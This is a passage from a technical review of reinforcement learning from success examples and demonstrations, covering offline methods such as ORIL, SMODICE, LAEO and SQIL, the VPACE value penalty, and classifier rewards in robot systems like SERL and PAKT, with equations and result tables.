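The critic has a similar problem with actions. Its update for a recorded transition uses its value estimate for the action the policy would take next, and that action may not be in the data. If the estimate is too high, the policy shifts toward the action, and the agent cannot try it and find out that it fails. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the values of unfamiliar ones. *SR-Reward* (2025), which learns a reward from demonstrations, lowers the reward itself for states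 and actions far from the demonstrations.

The reward model also has to label the data it was trained on. If that data served as negatives, an overfitted model can score all of it at 0, including the successes. But the share of successes in a fixed dataset does not rise as the policy improves, so the reward for success no longer shrinks during training.

### ORIL: label the data, then train the policy

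*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* presents offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL), which trains a reward model to separate demonstrations from unlabeled episodes, uses it to label all the data with rewards, and then trains a policy. To limit memorization, ORIL trains the reward model on only half of the unlabeled episodes but trains the policy on all of them.

The policy learns by *critic-regularized regression* (CRR). A critic estimates the Q-function from the labeled data, and the policy copies a recorded action only if the critic prefers it to an action sampled from the policy:

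loss = −log π(a | s) if Q(s, a) > Q(s, a_π), and 0 otherwise

Here a is the recorded action and a_π is the policy's own. If the critic assigns a value of 0.7 to a and 0.5 to a_π, the update moves the policy toward a. If the value of a is 0.4 instead, the transition doesn't change the policy. When the critic overestimates the value of an unrecorded action, the update can skip a good example, but it never trains the policy to copy the unrecorded action.

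As in Xu and Denil's experiments, ORIL's positives are whole demonstrations, so its results are only indirect evidence about success examples.

The main experiments used camera images from a simulated arm that had to put an object in a box, insert an object, slide one, or stack a banana. Each task had 8,000 recorded episodes. The researchers randomly chose one in 16 of the successful episodes as demonstrations, which gave 161 to 298 per task. They estimated that about 25 percent of episodes were successful, but the 298 demonstrations for the banana task imply about 60 percent. Either way, the unlabeled data contained many more successes than the demonstrations did.

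The researchers compared the PU loss with TRAIL, with a version that used only data augmentation and the split, and with *flat rewards*. Flat rewards need no reward model. They follow SQIL's rule of giving 1 for every step of a demonstration and 0 for every other step. The table shows average returns on two of the tasks, where the agent earns 1 for each step at which the task is complete.

| Reward | Slide | Stack banana |
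|---|---|---|
| PU loss | 214 | 257 |
| TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| Augmentation and split only | 173 | 232 |
| Flat rewards | 58 | 208 |

TRAIL led on sliding by less than the variation between runs, but it was far behind on stacking. Without either technique, performance dropped on three of the four tasks. Flat rewards, which a completely overfitted reward model would produce, did much worse than even the simplest learned reward.

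On the insertion task, with the same 189 demonstrations, ORIL improved as unlabeled episodes were added until it performed as well as the demonstrations, and it beat behavior cloning on all four tasks. Doubling the datasets for four simulated control tasks with episodes from poor policies raised ORIL's score by 10 percent on turning an object with a finger and by 1 percent on walking, but lowered it by 13 percent on swimming and 27 percent on running. Behavior cloning on all the data got worse on all four, because it copies the bad actions that CRR can filter out.

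The choice of policy learner mattered as much as the reward. GAIL with D4PG, an ordinary actor-critic method, earned returns close to zero on the same kind of fixed data. Konyushkova and colleagues gave CRR and D4PG the same learned reward on the four arm tasks, and CRR did reasonably well on all of them. D4PG failed completely, although it had reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward. Konyushkova's team suggests that CRR tolerates errors in the reward because only its critic uses the reward, while its policy copies recorded actions.

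### Finding the successful part of a demonstration

Konyushkova and colleagues tried to reward only the part of a demonstration in which the task is complete. Their *time-guided reward* labels every step up to time t₀ as 0 and every later step as 1. It labels every step of the unlabeled episodes as 0.

Because the same t₀ applies to every demonstration, some of these labels are wrong. To refine them, the program divides the data in half and trains a classifier on each half. Each classifier then relabels the half it has not seen, and the program trains two new classifiers on the new labels. The program repeats this for a few rounds. This method was consistently among the best on the four tasks, using 181 to 371 demonstrations.

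Another experiment comes closer to learning from success examples. It used only 16 to 47 demonstrations per task, but every frame was labeled to show whether the task was done. A reward model trained on these frames alone gave uneven results, sometimes no better than behavior cloning. When the researchers also trained the reward model on the unlabeled episodes, treating them as failures, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Using eight times as many labeled demonstrations made little further difference.

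Some of those unlabeled episodes were successes, so the classifier's training data included false negatives, as in VICE. The benefit of training on many more failures apparently outweighed the harm from these false negatives.

To choose settings such as t₀ for these methods, the researchers labeled another 59 to 101 episodes per task, more than the number of demonstrations with frame labels. A user who has only success examples would also have to collect such a validation set. The settings did not have to be optimal, though, since some reward models with low precision still produced good policies.

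### Giving unlabeled data zero reward

A simpler approach gives all unlabeled data the lowest possible reward. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied this in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a small dataset with true rewards and a large one without any. They set every reward in the large dataset to 0 and trained on both.

Suppose a fraction f(s, a) of the recorded transitions with state s and action a come from the labeled dataset. If the true reward is r(s, a), the average reward in the combined data is

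f(s, a) · r(s, a)

If f is 0.1 everywhere, all rewards shrink to a tenth of their value and the best policy stays the same. But if f varies, the ranking of actions can change. For example, two ways of shelving a book might both deserve a reward of 1. The first appears 10 times in the labeled data and 90 times in the unlabeled data, so its average reward is 0.1. The second appears 10 times in each, so its average is 0.5, and the agent will prefer it even though both are equally good.

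The method introduces this *reward bias* but reduces *sampling error*, the error from estimating outcomes with too few transitions. In the bound that Yu and colleagues prove, sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a state, so 100 times as much data cuts it to a tenth. Sampling error also grows with the square of the task's effective length, 1 / (1 − γ), while reward bias grows only in proportion to that length. Extra data with wrong rewards is therefore most useful when the task is long and the labeled dataset is small.

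They tested different combinations on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a graded reward for moving forward. The labeled dataset had 10,000 transitions and the unlabeled one about a million. "Expert", "medium" and "random" describe the policies that collected the data.

| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zero reward for the rest | True reward for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
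| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

In the second row, adding data lowers the score at least as much with true rewards as with zeros, so the wrong rewards are not the cause. In the fourth row, adding data with zeros ruins the score, and the wrong rewards are the cause, because the same data with true rewards raises it. Good unlabeled data helps even though its rewards are the most wrong, because offline methods stay close to the recorded behavior, which the good data improves.

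The method also worked on tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On four tasks of opening and closing a door and a drawer, giving the unlabeled data zero rewards led to an average success rate of 56 percent, compared with 33 percent for the labeled data alone. Learning a reward predictor from the labeled data gave 41 percent, an offline version of VICE 22 percent, and an offline version of RCE 1 percent. About 60 percent of the unlabeled data was successful, so most of the zeros were wrong. Yu and colleagues raised the success rate to 71 percent by keeping only the unlabeled transitions with high estimated values compared with the labeled data. On Hopper, the same filter raised the 9.9 in the fourth row to 33.2.

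They attribute the reward predictor's poor results to occasional overestimates, which lead the policy to seek out the overestimated states. A reward of zero avoids this problem because it is never too high. Lin and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that missed rewards do less damage than false ones.

ORIL's flat rewards performed badly even though they also give unlabeled data a reward of 0, probably because of how they label demonstrations. They give a reward of 1 to every step of a demonstration, even while the arm is still reaching, and these false rewards do the most damage. In the data used by Yu and colleagues, a labeled step before the task is done keeps its true reward of 0. ORIL's agent also learned from images, and demonstrations made up only 2 to 4 percent of the episodes, so the critic could memorize which images came with a reward.

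The frame-label experiment by Konyushkova and colleagues supports the first explanation. It used the same four tasks and also labeled all other episodes 0, but its positives were correct. It nearly matched the true reward. But it trained a reward model too, so the positives were not the only difference. Labeling everything else 0 is probably less risky for success examples, which show only completed tasks, than ORIL's flat-reward result suggests.

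### Matching the distribution of success examples

Ma and colleagues do without an ordinary actor-critic learner. As described earlier, they turn example-based control into minimizing the reverse KL divergence between ρ(s), the policy's discounted future state distribution, and g(s), the distribution of the success examples. Measuring ρ directly would require running the policy. Their method, SMODICE, avoids this by introducing u(s), the distribution of states in the dataset:

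Σ ρ(s) · log( ρ(s) / g(s) ) = Σ ρ(s) · log( u(s) / g(s) ) + Σ ρ(s) · log( ρ(s) / u(s) )

The last sum is the KL divergence between the policy's states and the dataset's states. It cannot exceed the KL divergence between their state-action pairs, because including the actions can only add differences. Substituting the larger quantity gives an upper bound, and minimizing that bound means maximizing

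E[ log( g(s) / u(s) ) ] − KL( ρ(s, a) ‖ u(s, a) ), with s drawn from ρ

The first term is an ordinary reinforcement learning objective. Its reward, R(s) = log( g(s) / u(s) ), is the log-odds of an ideal classifier that uses the dataset as its negatives. The second term penalizes the policy for departing from the recorded behavior. The derivation assumes that every kind of success in the examples also occurs in the dataset.

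Only some distributions ρ are possible, since an agent cannot be in a state without starting there or arriving from another one. Enforcing this rule adds a multiplier V(s) for every state, which plays the role of a value function. Once V is known, the best policy's distribution is the dataset's distribution multiplied by a weight for each recorded action. The weight depends on

A(s, a) = R(s) + γ · E[ V(s′) ] − V(s)

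A(s, a) is high when an action leads to a better state than expected. With the KL divergence, each recorded action has a weight proportional to exp A(s, a), and the policy learns to copy the actions according to these weights.

SMODICE trains the classifier, then V, then the policy, finishing each before starting the next. RCE has to alternate between updating its classifier and its policy, which Ma and colleagues believe makes training less stable.

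The exponential can cause numerical problems, so for tasks with success examples they replaced the KL divergence with the χ² divergence. The weight becomes max(0, 1 + A(s, a)), so an action with A = 1 gets a weight of 2 and one with A = −1 gets a weight of 0. This works in practice but weakens the theory, which requires the replacement to be at least as large as the KL divergence. The χ² term can be smaller. For example, if a policy always takes one of two equally common actions, the χ² term is 0.5 and the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

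The experiments used 300 success states for each of four simulated tasks:

- moving a point to one side of a square, with data that went to all four sides equally often
- walking a four-legged robot through a maze
- moving a kettle
- closing in on the right position for a microwave door, in data where the robot often handled other objects first

SMODICE did best on all four tasks and was the only method to solve the microwave task. An offline version of RCE solved the other three, but its solutions were worse than SMODICE's and its performance fluctuated during training. ORIL made no progress on most of the tasks. In the maze, ORIL did better than SMODICE when given a full demonstration but much worse when given only success states, so a method that works well with demonstrations will not necessarily work well with success states alone.

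This version of ORIL trained its policy with TD3-BC instead of the original's CRR. The choice of learner mattered a lot in Konyushkova and colleagues' experiments, so the comparison may understate ORIL's performance. The success states also came from the offline dataset itself, where a program selected them with the true success rule, so they matched the recorded images more closely than a user's photographs would.

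*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* shows that SMODICE has trouble when recorded episodes have missing steps. In a large state space, each state usually occurs only once, first as the next state s′ of one transition and then as the starting state s of another. With the KL divergence, training pushes V down where the state is s′ and up where it is s. If the second transition is missing, nothing stops V from falling forever. SMODICE often collapsed when steps were deleted from the data for four walking and running tasks.

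Their alternative, TAILO, needs no value function. It weights the recorded action at step i by the classifier's scores for the rest of the episode:

W(s_i, a_i) = Σ γ^j · exp( α · R(s_{i+j}) ), summing over j = 0, 1, 2, …

where α controls how strongly high scores stand out. The sum treats the last state of an episode as if it repeated forever. With γ = 0.998, as in the experiments, that state counts 500 times as much as a single visit, so the actions in an episode that ends in success get large weights. The drawback is that TAILO needs recorded episodes, or long stretches of them, that already lead to success.

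Later work continues to use this approach and to raise concerns about its stability. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a generalization of SMODICE that combines its divergences with another distance between distributions and estimates the policy's states more accurately. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) describes such methods as often sensitive to the dataset's contents. Its method, like *SR-Reward*, learns from demonstrations, not from success states alone.

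### Predicting which examples an action leads to

Hatch and colleagues learn a model of where actions lead and use the success examples only afterward. Their method, learning to achieve examples offline (LAEO), trains a classifier like the one in C-learning, but takes all its positives from later in the same episode. For a possible future state s₊, the ideal log-odds are

f(s, a, s₊) = log p^β(s₊ | s, a) − log u(s₊)

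where β is the policy that collected the data. As before, the odds, exp f, compare the chance of reaching s₊ after this action with the chance in general.

The reward, as noted earlier, is a constant c times the density ratio g(s) / u(s). The Q-function is the average reward over future states, divided by 1 − γ:

Q^β(s, a) = c / (1 − γ) · Σ p^β(s₊ | s, a) · g(s₊) / u(s₊) = c / (1 − γ) · E[ exp f(s, a, s\*) ]

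where s\* is a success example. The program can therefore rate an action by averaging exp f over the examples. In the bookshelf task, suppose 60 percent of the examples show the left slot and 40 percent the right. An action that makes the left slot three times as likely as usual and leaves the right slot unchanged scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2.

LAEO trains its classifier on the large dataset and applies it only to the few success examples, whereas a reward classifier is trained on those few examples and then applied to the large dataset. Hatch and colleagues expected LAEO's approach to help when examples are scarce. On a simulated block-pushing task with camera images, LAEO did as well with one success example as with 200, while ORIL got worse as the number of examples fell. With 200 examples, LAEO also kept improving as the dataset grew from about 4,000 to 300,000 episodes, but ORIL stopped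 improving.

The disadvantage is that Q^β describes the policy that recorded the data rather than the one being trained. Suppose the recorded robot took the correct turn at a junction only 10 percent of the time. LAEO would rate the route to that junction below another route with a 30 percent success rate, even if a policy that always turned correctly would never fail. Methods that repeatedly update their values for the new policy can correct this ranking. LAEO improves on the recorded policy only once, and a second term in its objective rewards copying the recorded actions.

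All but one of the experiments also used a shortcut, training the policy to maximize the average of f instead of the logarithm of the average of exp f. These objectives can rank actions differently when there are several kinds of success. Suppose half the examples show the left slot and half show the right. An action that makes the left slot 30 times as likely and the right slot a hundredth as likely has a high average exp f, about 15. But its average f is −0.6, lower than the 0 for an action that changes neither probability, so the shortcut penalizes a robot for committing to one slot. The experiment that didn't use the shortcut had drawers in several positions, and its examples differed.

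Hatch and colleagues tested six simulated tasks with datasets in which 45 to 50 percent of episodes succeeded. The baselines were behavior cloning and two versions of ORIL trained with TD3-BC, one of which used the PU loss. LAEO clearly outperformed the baselines at pushing a block, with and without images, and at opening a window. The ORIL versions, which learn rewards, matched it on the easier tasks of reaching a point and closing a drawer. LAEO still matched or outperformed them on three tasks when only 8 to 12 percent of episodes in the data succeeded. When the gripper hid the block from the camera, LAEO succeeded in 51.9 percent of attempts and ORIL in 33.9 percent.

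The comparison leaves out SMODICE and RCE. Hatch and colleagues say that methods like RCE had not yet been adapted to offline data, but Ma and colleagues and Yu and colleagues had each tested an offline version the year before. One version solved three of four tasks and the other almost never succeeded, so an offline RCE result reflects the adaptation and the data as much as RCE itself.

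## 2024–2025: exploration and overestimated values

The offline methods learned from data that already contained successes. An agent that collects its own data usually starts without any, and its examples of successful outcomes, like the picture of a loaded dishwasher, do not show it how to achieve its first success.

Suppose a robot arm has to stack one block on another, which requires reaching for a block, grasping it, lifting it and placing it. If random movements complete each step one time in 20, they complete all four in one attempt out of 160,000. Until that happens, the agent may assign a high value to the success examples, but that value can't propagate back to the starting state because the replay buffer contains no transition that leads to anything like them.

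Ablett and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new states to SQIL, using the same novelty measure that had helped a robot hand learn without resets. The bonus brought no improvement, possibly because the agent pursued novelty instead of the task. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rewards an agent for staying close to its earlier successful attempts and away from its failed ones. This speeds up learning from a sparse reward. It also leaves the best policy unchanged, although the proof assumes a deterministic environment. Because the method relies on past successes, it probably helps most once the agent has had a few.

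### Examples of intermediate stages

A user can also supply examples of intermediate steps. In *Example-Driven Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Solving Long-Horizon Visuomotor Tasks*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2021) divided each skill of a real robot arm into stages and trained a success classifier for each stage. Their method, EMBER, can therefore reward the robot before it completes the whole skill. EMBER chooses actions by using a learned model to predict the next few camera images and searching for the outcome with the highest Q-value.

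For longer tasks, a standard planning program puts the skills in order. The classifiers supply the facts it needs, such as whether a drawer is open. The robot repeats a skill until the classifier's score passes 0.5, so it can pick an object up again if it drops it. It completed 17 of 20 attempts at each of three tasks, which required at least 8, 9 and 12 skills. When it performed each skill without checking the result, it completed only 10 or 11 of 20.

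Stage rewards also improved some individual skills. The robot grasped an object from the desk in 18 of 20 attempts with stage rewards, and in 12 of 20 with a single reward for the whole skill. It inserted a marker into a holder every time with either type of reward. Both versions learned from the same data, which the robot had collected with stage rewards, so this comparison does not measure how much stage rewards helped exploration.

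Collecting the images for all 14 skills took less than six hours, but the robot needed about 16 hours of practice per skill. A person also had to choose the skills, divide them into stages and define the planner's symbols. Ablett and colleagues object that EMBER needs the planner even after training and moves the robot very slowly. Their method, VPACE, uses intermediate examples only during training.

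### SQIL: constant rewards instead of a classifier

VPACE builds on SQIL, short for soft Q imitation learning. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, wanted to imitate full demonstrations without training a reward model. Half of every training batch comes from the demonstrations, with a reward of 1, and half from the agent's own experience, with a reward of 0. For a dataset X and a constant reward r, the error is

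δ²(X, r) = average of ( Q(s, a) − r − γ · V(s′) )²

where V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′) is a smooth version of the maximum over actions. Training minimizes

δ²(demonstrations, 1) + λ · δ²(agent's data, 0)

with λ usually set to 1. The agent does not have to reach a demonstrated state to learn that it is valuable, because the demonstrations are in its buffer from the start.

The constant reward looks arbitrary, but Reddy and colleagues derive it from behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions. If the policy chooses actions in proportion to exp Q, cloning minimizes −Q(s, a) + V(s) for each demonstrated pair. This does not tell the agent what to do in other states. They therefore add a penalty λx², where x = Q(s, a) − γV(s′) is the reward that the Q-function implies. The sum can be rearranged as

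−Q(s, a) + V(s) + λx² = λ( x − 1/(2λ) )² + V(s) − γV(s′) + constant

The squared term now pushes the reward on the demonstrations toward a positive value, 1/(2λ). If γ is 1 and the final state has a value of zero, the V terms cancel along each demonstration and leave only the value of its starting state. SQIL drops this starting-state term.

The derivation explains where SQIL's reward comes from, but Reddy and colleagues had no proof that the agent would visit states as often as the expert does, even with unlimited demonstrations. When they started a simulated moon landing somewhere the demonstrations never did, SQIL succeeded in 89 percent of attempts, compared with 67 percent for GAIL and 7 percent for behavior cloning. Keeping the starting-state term lowered SQIL's success rate to 66 percent. Replacing the agent's own experience with data from random actions lowered it to 47 percent.

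SQIL does not remove the comparison between two sets of data that a classifier makes. If a state occurs with frequency g(s) among the examples and u(s) in the agent's data, its average reward under equal sampling is

g(s) / ( g(s) + u(s) )

which is exactly the output of an ideal classifier, so the reward for success shrinks as the agent improves, as it does in VICE. Reddy and colleagues noticed this decline and found that it did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had settled.

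The formula also means that SQIL and RCE can produce different behavior. In the earlier example of a small robot and two shelves, the density ratios were 40 for the high shelf and 2.5 for the low one. RCE would have the robot aim high, although it misses that shelf nine times out of ten. SQIL's rewards are 0.98 for the high shelf and 0.71 for the low one, so aiming high is worth about 0.1 on average and aiming low 0.71. SQIL would have the robot aim low, because its reward cannot exceed 1 however rare a state is in the agent's data.

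Although SQIL was meant for demonstrations, Eysenbach and colleagues found that it did better with success examples than with states from whole demonstrations. They suggest that it may be solving a version of example-based control.

### Practicing simpler tasks

VPACE stands for value-penalized auxiliary control from examples. Besides examples of the main task, the user supplies examples of a few *auxiliary tasks*: reaching an object, grasping it, lifting it and releasing it. Each task has its own policy and Q-function. Sharing network weights between the tasks made the results substantially worse.

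A *scheduler* switches between these policies during an episode. For the block tasks, an episode has eight periods. About half the time, the scheduler follows a hand-written sequence, such as reach, lift, main task and release, performed twice. Otherwise it draws a task at random for each period, with probability 0.5 for the main task and 0.125 for each of the four auxiliary tasks.

All the experience goes into one replay buffer, and every policy learns from all of it. This requires off-policy learning, since most of the data for the stacking policy comes from policies for other tasks. If the reaching, grasping and lifting policies each succeed half the time, the arm holds a block in the air in one attempt out of eight. If a random movement then places the block correctly one time in 20, the first success takes about 160 attempts instead of 160,000. After training, the robot uses only the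 main policy, without the scheduler or a planner.

### Why values rise too high

The varied data creates a problem that also occurs in offline learning. The main task's Q-function has to estimate the value of actions that the data may not contain. The lifting policy may have brought the arm to a state in which the main policy has never acted, so the network has to extrapolate what the main policy would achieve there. If the estimate is too high, the policy heads for the overvalued state.

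An ordinary agent makes the same kind of error, but it soon visits the overvalued state and collects data that corrects the error. With a scheduler, the main policy controls the robot only part of the time, while the other policies keep adding unfamiliar states to the data. That would explain why Ablett and colleagues saw much more overestimation with auxiliary tasks, though they present the link between varied data and overestimation as a hypothesis.

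The success examples reveal which estimates are impossible. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each example earns a reward of 1 and leads back to itself. Its value is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

A state one step from success earns 0 now, so it should be worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. No state can be worth more than 100. If the network estimates the value of an unfamiliar state at 130, the state before it gets a target of 0.99 × 130 = 128.7, and the agent will choose either state over completing the task.

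VPACE adds a penalty to the loss for estimates outside the possible range:

λ · average of [ max( Q(s, a) − Q_max, 0 )² + max( Q_min − Q(s, a), 0 )² ]

The average is over the replay buffer. Q_max is the mean value that the network currently assigns to the success examples, and Q_min is the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 0 here. The experiments use λ = 10. If Q_max is 100, the penalty is 10 × 30² = 9,000 for an estimate of 130 and zero for an estimate of 99.

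| State | Correct value | Estimate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success example | 100 | 100 | sets the limit |
| One step from success | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar failure | 0 | 130 | 9,000 |
| Another unfamiliar failure | 0 | 95 | 0 |

The penalty misses the error in the last row, where a failure is estimated at 95, because that value is within the possible range. It is the same kind of error, but the agent will still choose real success if it has learned how to reach it, and visiting the failure will eventually correct the estimate.

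The limit follows the estimated value of the examples, which is not always 100. This value is still rising early in training, and it can fall later because the agent's own successes get a reward of 0. If the agent reaches a successful state as often as it occurs among the examples and stays there, the average reward is 0.5 and the value drops toward 50. A fixed limit of 100 would be simpler, but it would then let a failure valued at 80 rank above success. The program takes the median of the last 50 estimates to reduce noise in the limit.

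Ablett and colleagues write that a very large λ guarantees that the training target for an ordinary state never exceeds the target for a success. The guarantee is weaker in practice because the penalty applies to actions recorded in the buffer, while the targets use actions the current policy would choose. It therefore depends on the network assigning similar values to both.

The experiments used a reward of −1 instead of 0 for the agent's own data, which improved performance, and the program multiplied all rewards by 0.1. The possible values therefore ranged from −10 to 10.

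### What the auxiliary tasks and the penalty contributed

Ablett and colleagues tested VPACE on 19 simulated tasks, with 200 examples for each main and auxiliary task and five random seeds per method. The tasks included stacking blocks, inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimeter of clearance, and most of the manipulation tasks from the RCE paper. Only VPACE solved all of the tasks consistently, and its lead was largest on the hardest ones.

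Part of that lead comes from extra information. A block task with four auxiliary tasks uses 1,000 examples, whereas SQIL alone received 200. Users can collect fewer examples per task if they can reuse the auxiliary ones, as was partly possible for the block tasks.

Two further tasks used a real robot arm, with 50 examples each for the main task, for reaching and for grasping. Collecting them took less than a minute. VPACE learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL learned neither. The tasks were simplified. The arm could move only along a line for the drawer and in a plane for the door, and a printed marker gave the program the position of each. The researchers also ended an episode as soon as the robot succeeded. The learning program never received this success signal, but stopping early kept its buffer from filling with successes labeled as failures,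 much as it did in TRAIL.

When the researchers removed the penalty but kept the auxiliary tasks, performance on the block tasks got worse as training continued. They stopped two of these agents partway through training and found that both valued some failures, such as grasping both blocks at once or nearly inserting the wrong block, above the success examples. The policies went to those states instead of the goal. On most of the other simulated tasks, the penalty made no difference. Some robot-hand policies performed reasonably well with values far above the limit, so overestimation is harmful only when it changes which actions look best.

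Adding the penalty to SQIL without auxiliary tasks improved its performance or left it unchanged, but SQIL still did far worse than VPACE on the complex tasks. Exploration was therefore the larger obstacle, and the penalty mattered mainly because the auxiliary tasks used to improve exploration had made the values unstable. Two existing methods for restraining Q-values, one that shrinks all of them and one that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, produced no successes when they replaced the penalty.

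Changing λ to 1 or 100 had no effect, so the user does not have to tune it carefully. But reducing the number of examples per task from 200 to 100 slightly lowered performance on insertion, and reducing it to 10 lowered performance substantially. On a task that required unstacking the blocks before restacking them, VPACE with 10 examples still did far better than all the other methods with 200.

All the agents received numerical measurements, which makes 10 examples more informative than 10 photographs would be. Each task also had roughly one kind of success, and Ablett and colleagues do not know how well VPACE would handle a task with several, such as placing a book in either of two slots.

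### Conflicting results for RCE and SQIL

SQIL was a natural basis for VPACE because it outperformed the alternatives in the same experiments, even without the penalty or auxiliary tasks. RCE almost always did worse than SQIL. Eysenbach and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2021, when their SQIL baseline made progress on only the two easiest of the seven manipulation tasks.

The comparisons differed in several ways:

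| Comparison | n-step returns | SQIL's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 paper | RCE only | disputed | RCE far ahead |
| Rerun of the 2021 code | both | cross-entropy | nearly equal |
| New code, Sawyer arm and robot hand | both | squared error | SQIL usually ahead |
| New code, block tasks | neither | squared error | SQIL usually ahead |

Most of RCE's advantage in the 2021 result probably came from its n-step returns. The clearest evidence for this is the near tie in the rerun by Ablett and colleagues, but that is an average across the 2021 tasks and could hide differences on individual ones.

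It is less clear which loss function the SQIL baseline used. RCE uses *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers, while the original SQIL uses squared error. The 2021 paper states that its SQIL baseline used the standard Bellman loss, which normally means squared error, but according to Ablett and colleagues, the published code used cross-entropy. If so, the baseline lacked n-step returns and also used a different loss from the original SQIL.

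In the new experiments, SQIL with squared error outperformed all the cross-entropy versions on average, but it ran in different code and with other changes. On the Sawyer tasks, the original observations contained only the positions of the gripper and the object, so the agent could not tell how fast anything was moving. Ablett and colleagues gave it the last three observations at once (*frame stacking*) and added the position of the gripper's fingers. They also added small random variations to the success examples.

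These changes cannot explain why SQIL beat RCE in the new code, because both methods had them there. A faulty copy of RCE also seems unlikely, since the original code did no better. Other possible explanations remain. SQIL gave the agent's data a reward of −1 and treated a success example as leading to itself, whereas RCE gives each example a fixed target of 1 and a small weight. Neither method used n-step returns on the block tasks, and their absence may have hurt RCE more than SQIL.

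Settling the matter would require running both methods in one program with the same observations and changing one feature at a time. The four features to test separately are n-step returns, the loss, the reward for the agent's own data, and RCE's targets and weights. Testing every combination would take 16 versions, or 560 training runs with seven tasks and five seeds. Replacing only the loss in the 2021 code would be a smaller first step. The image tasks also need to be rerun, because the new experiments did not include any.

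## 2024–2026: success classifiers in current systems

Researchers have returned to an older design, the fixed classifier, in several recent systems that train real robots from camera images. They make it workable by supplying labeled failures along with the successes and giving the robot demonstrations.

### SERL, HIL-SERL and PAKT

*SERL* offers three kinds of reward: a hand-written rule, a classifier trained on labeled successes and failures, and VICE. It tests the first two on a real robot arm with two cameras. For each task, a person first steered the arm through 20 demonstrations. Half of every training batch came from these demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts, so the critic trained on successes from the start.

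| Task | Reward | Training time | Successes | Success rate relative to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a part into a circuit board | Hand-written rule | 20 minutes | 100 of 100 | 10 times |
| Routing a cable into a clip | Classifier | 31 minutes | 100 of 100 | 5 times |
| Moving an object between bins | Classifier | 105 minutes | 100 of 100 | 1.7 times |

The last column compares each policy with one that only copied demonstrations and had 100 of them instead of 20. The bin task took longest because the robot learned two policies, one to move the object and one to put it back.

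SERL's classifier gave a reward of log p(e = 1 | s), as in 2018. In Singh and colleagues' 2019 experiments on a real robot arm, policies trained with a fixed classifier never succeeded. SERL's better result could be due to its labeled failures, its demonstrations or a more efficient learning algorithm, but its experiments do not separate these effects.

HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds human corrections during training. *PAKT* builds on HIL-SERL and reruns it as a baseline. In both, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it does something unsafe or loses its alignment. PAKT stores each correction both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience.

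Like HIL-SERL, PAKT trains a separate classifier for each task. To collect the images, the operator steers the arm through short attempts and holds down a button while the task is complete. The program labels images recorded with the button down as successes and the rest as failures. The classifier is a ResNet-10, a small image network pretrained on ordinary photographs, with a few new layers on top. Training updates only the new layers and takes 100 steps. The reward is 1 if the classifier's score is above 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

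PAKT's own contributions concern movement. The operator guides the arm by hand instead of with a 3D mouse, and a new controller turns the policy's actions into smoother motion. After training, each policy made 100 attempts:

| Task | HIL-SERL success | PAKT success | HIL-SERL time | PAKT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg into a hole | 100% | 100% | 3.9 s | 2.2 s |
| Memory module into a slot | 88% | 98% | 5.2 s | 4.0 s |
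| Fixture into a tray | 99% | 99% | 3.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Power bar into a tray | 85% | 99% | 3.9 s | 2.0 s |

The times are averages over successful attempts. A hybrid with PAKT's controller and HIL-SERL's mouse succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of attempts. All three versions used the same kind of reward, so the classifier probably did not cause HIL-SERL's weaker results on the memory module and the power bar. The evidence is limited, though, because one operator did all the demonstrations and corrections, and only the memory task had repeated training runs.

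Neither *SERL* nor *PAKT* reports its classifiers' accuracy, and even 99 percent accuracy could be misleading. An attempt at the peg task lasts up to 150 steps. If the classifier wrongly rewarded 1 percent of failure images, independently of one another, 78 percent of failed attempts would contain at least one false reward. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, 14 percent would. Real errors cluster in similar images, so they would affect fewer attempts, but a policy can learn to return to the images that are wrongly rewarded.

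### Why use a threshold?

*PAKT* does not explain why it replaced the log-probability with a threshold, but a threshold can avoid rewarding the robot for irrelevant differences between failures. Suppose a fixed classifier scores one failure at 0.001 and another at 0.1. Their log-probabilities are −6.9 and −2.3, so the robot earns 4.6 more per step in the second failure than in the first, even though the scores may differ only because of the angle of the arm. With a threshold above 0.1, both failures earn 0.

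The threshold also removes reward differences between successes. A fully inserted memory module earns 1 whether its score is 0.90 or 0.99, so the robot gains nothing by finding a pose that the classifier scores higher. The threshold keeps the values in a known range too, whereas a log-probability can fall without limit as the score approaches zero.

A threshold of 0.85 is strict, since it corresponds to odds of 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.7. PAKT's classifier has twice as many failures as successes in its training data. If training samples them in that proportion, an ideal classifier rewards only images that are at least 11 times as common among the successes as among the failures. Raising the threshold prevents more false rewards but misses more successes. This is usually worthwhile because missed rewards do less damage than false ones.

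Applying a threshold to the classifier's score turns it into a sparse reward, so the robot gets no credit for progress. A module halfway into its slot might score 0.4 and one in midair 0.01, but both receive zero reward. Singh and colleagues had used mixup to make the score rise gradually, and a threshold discards that information.

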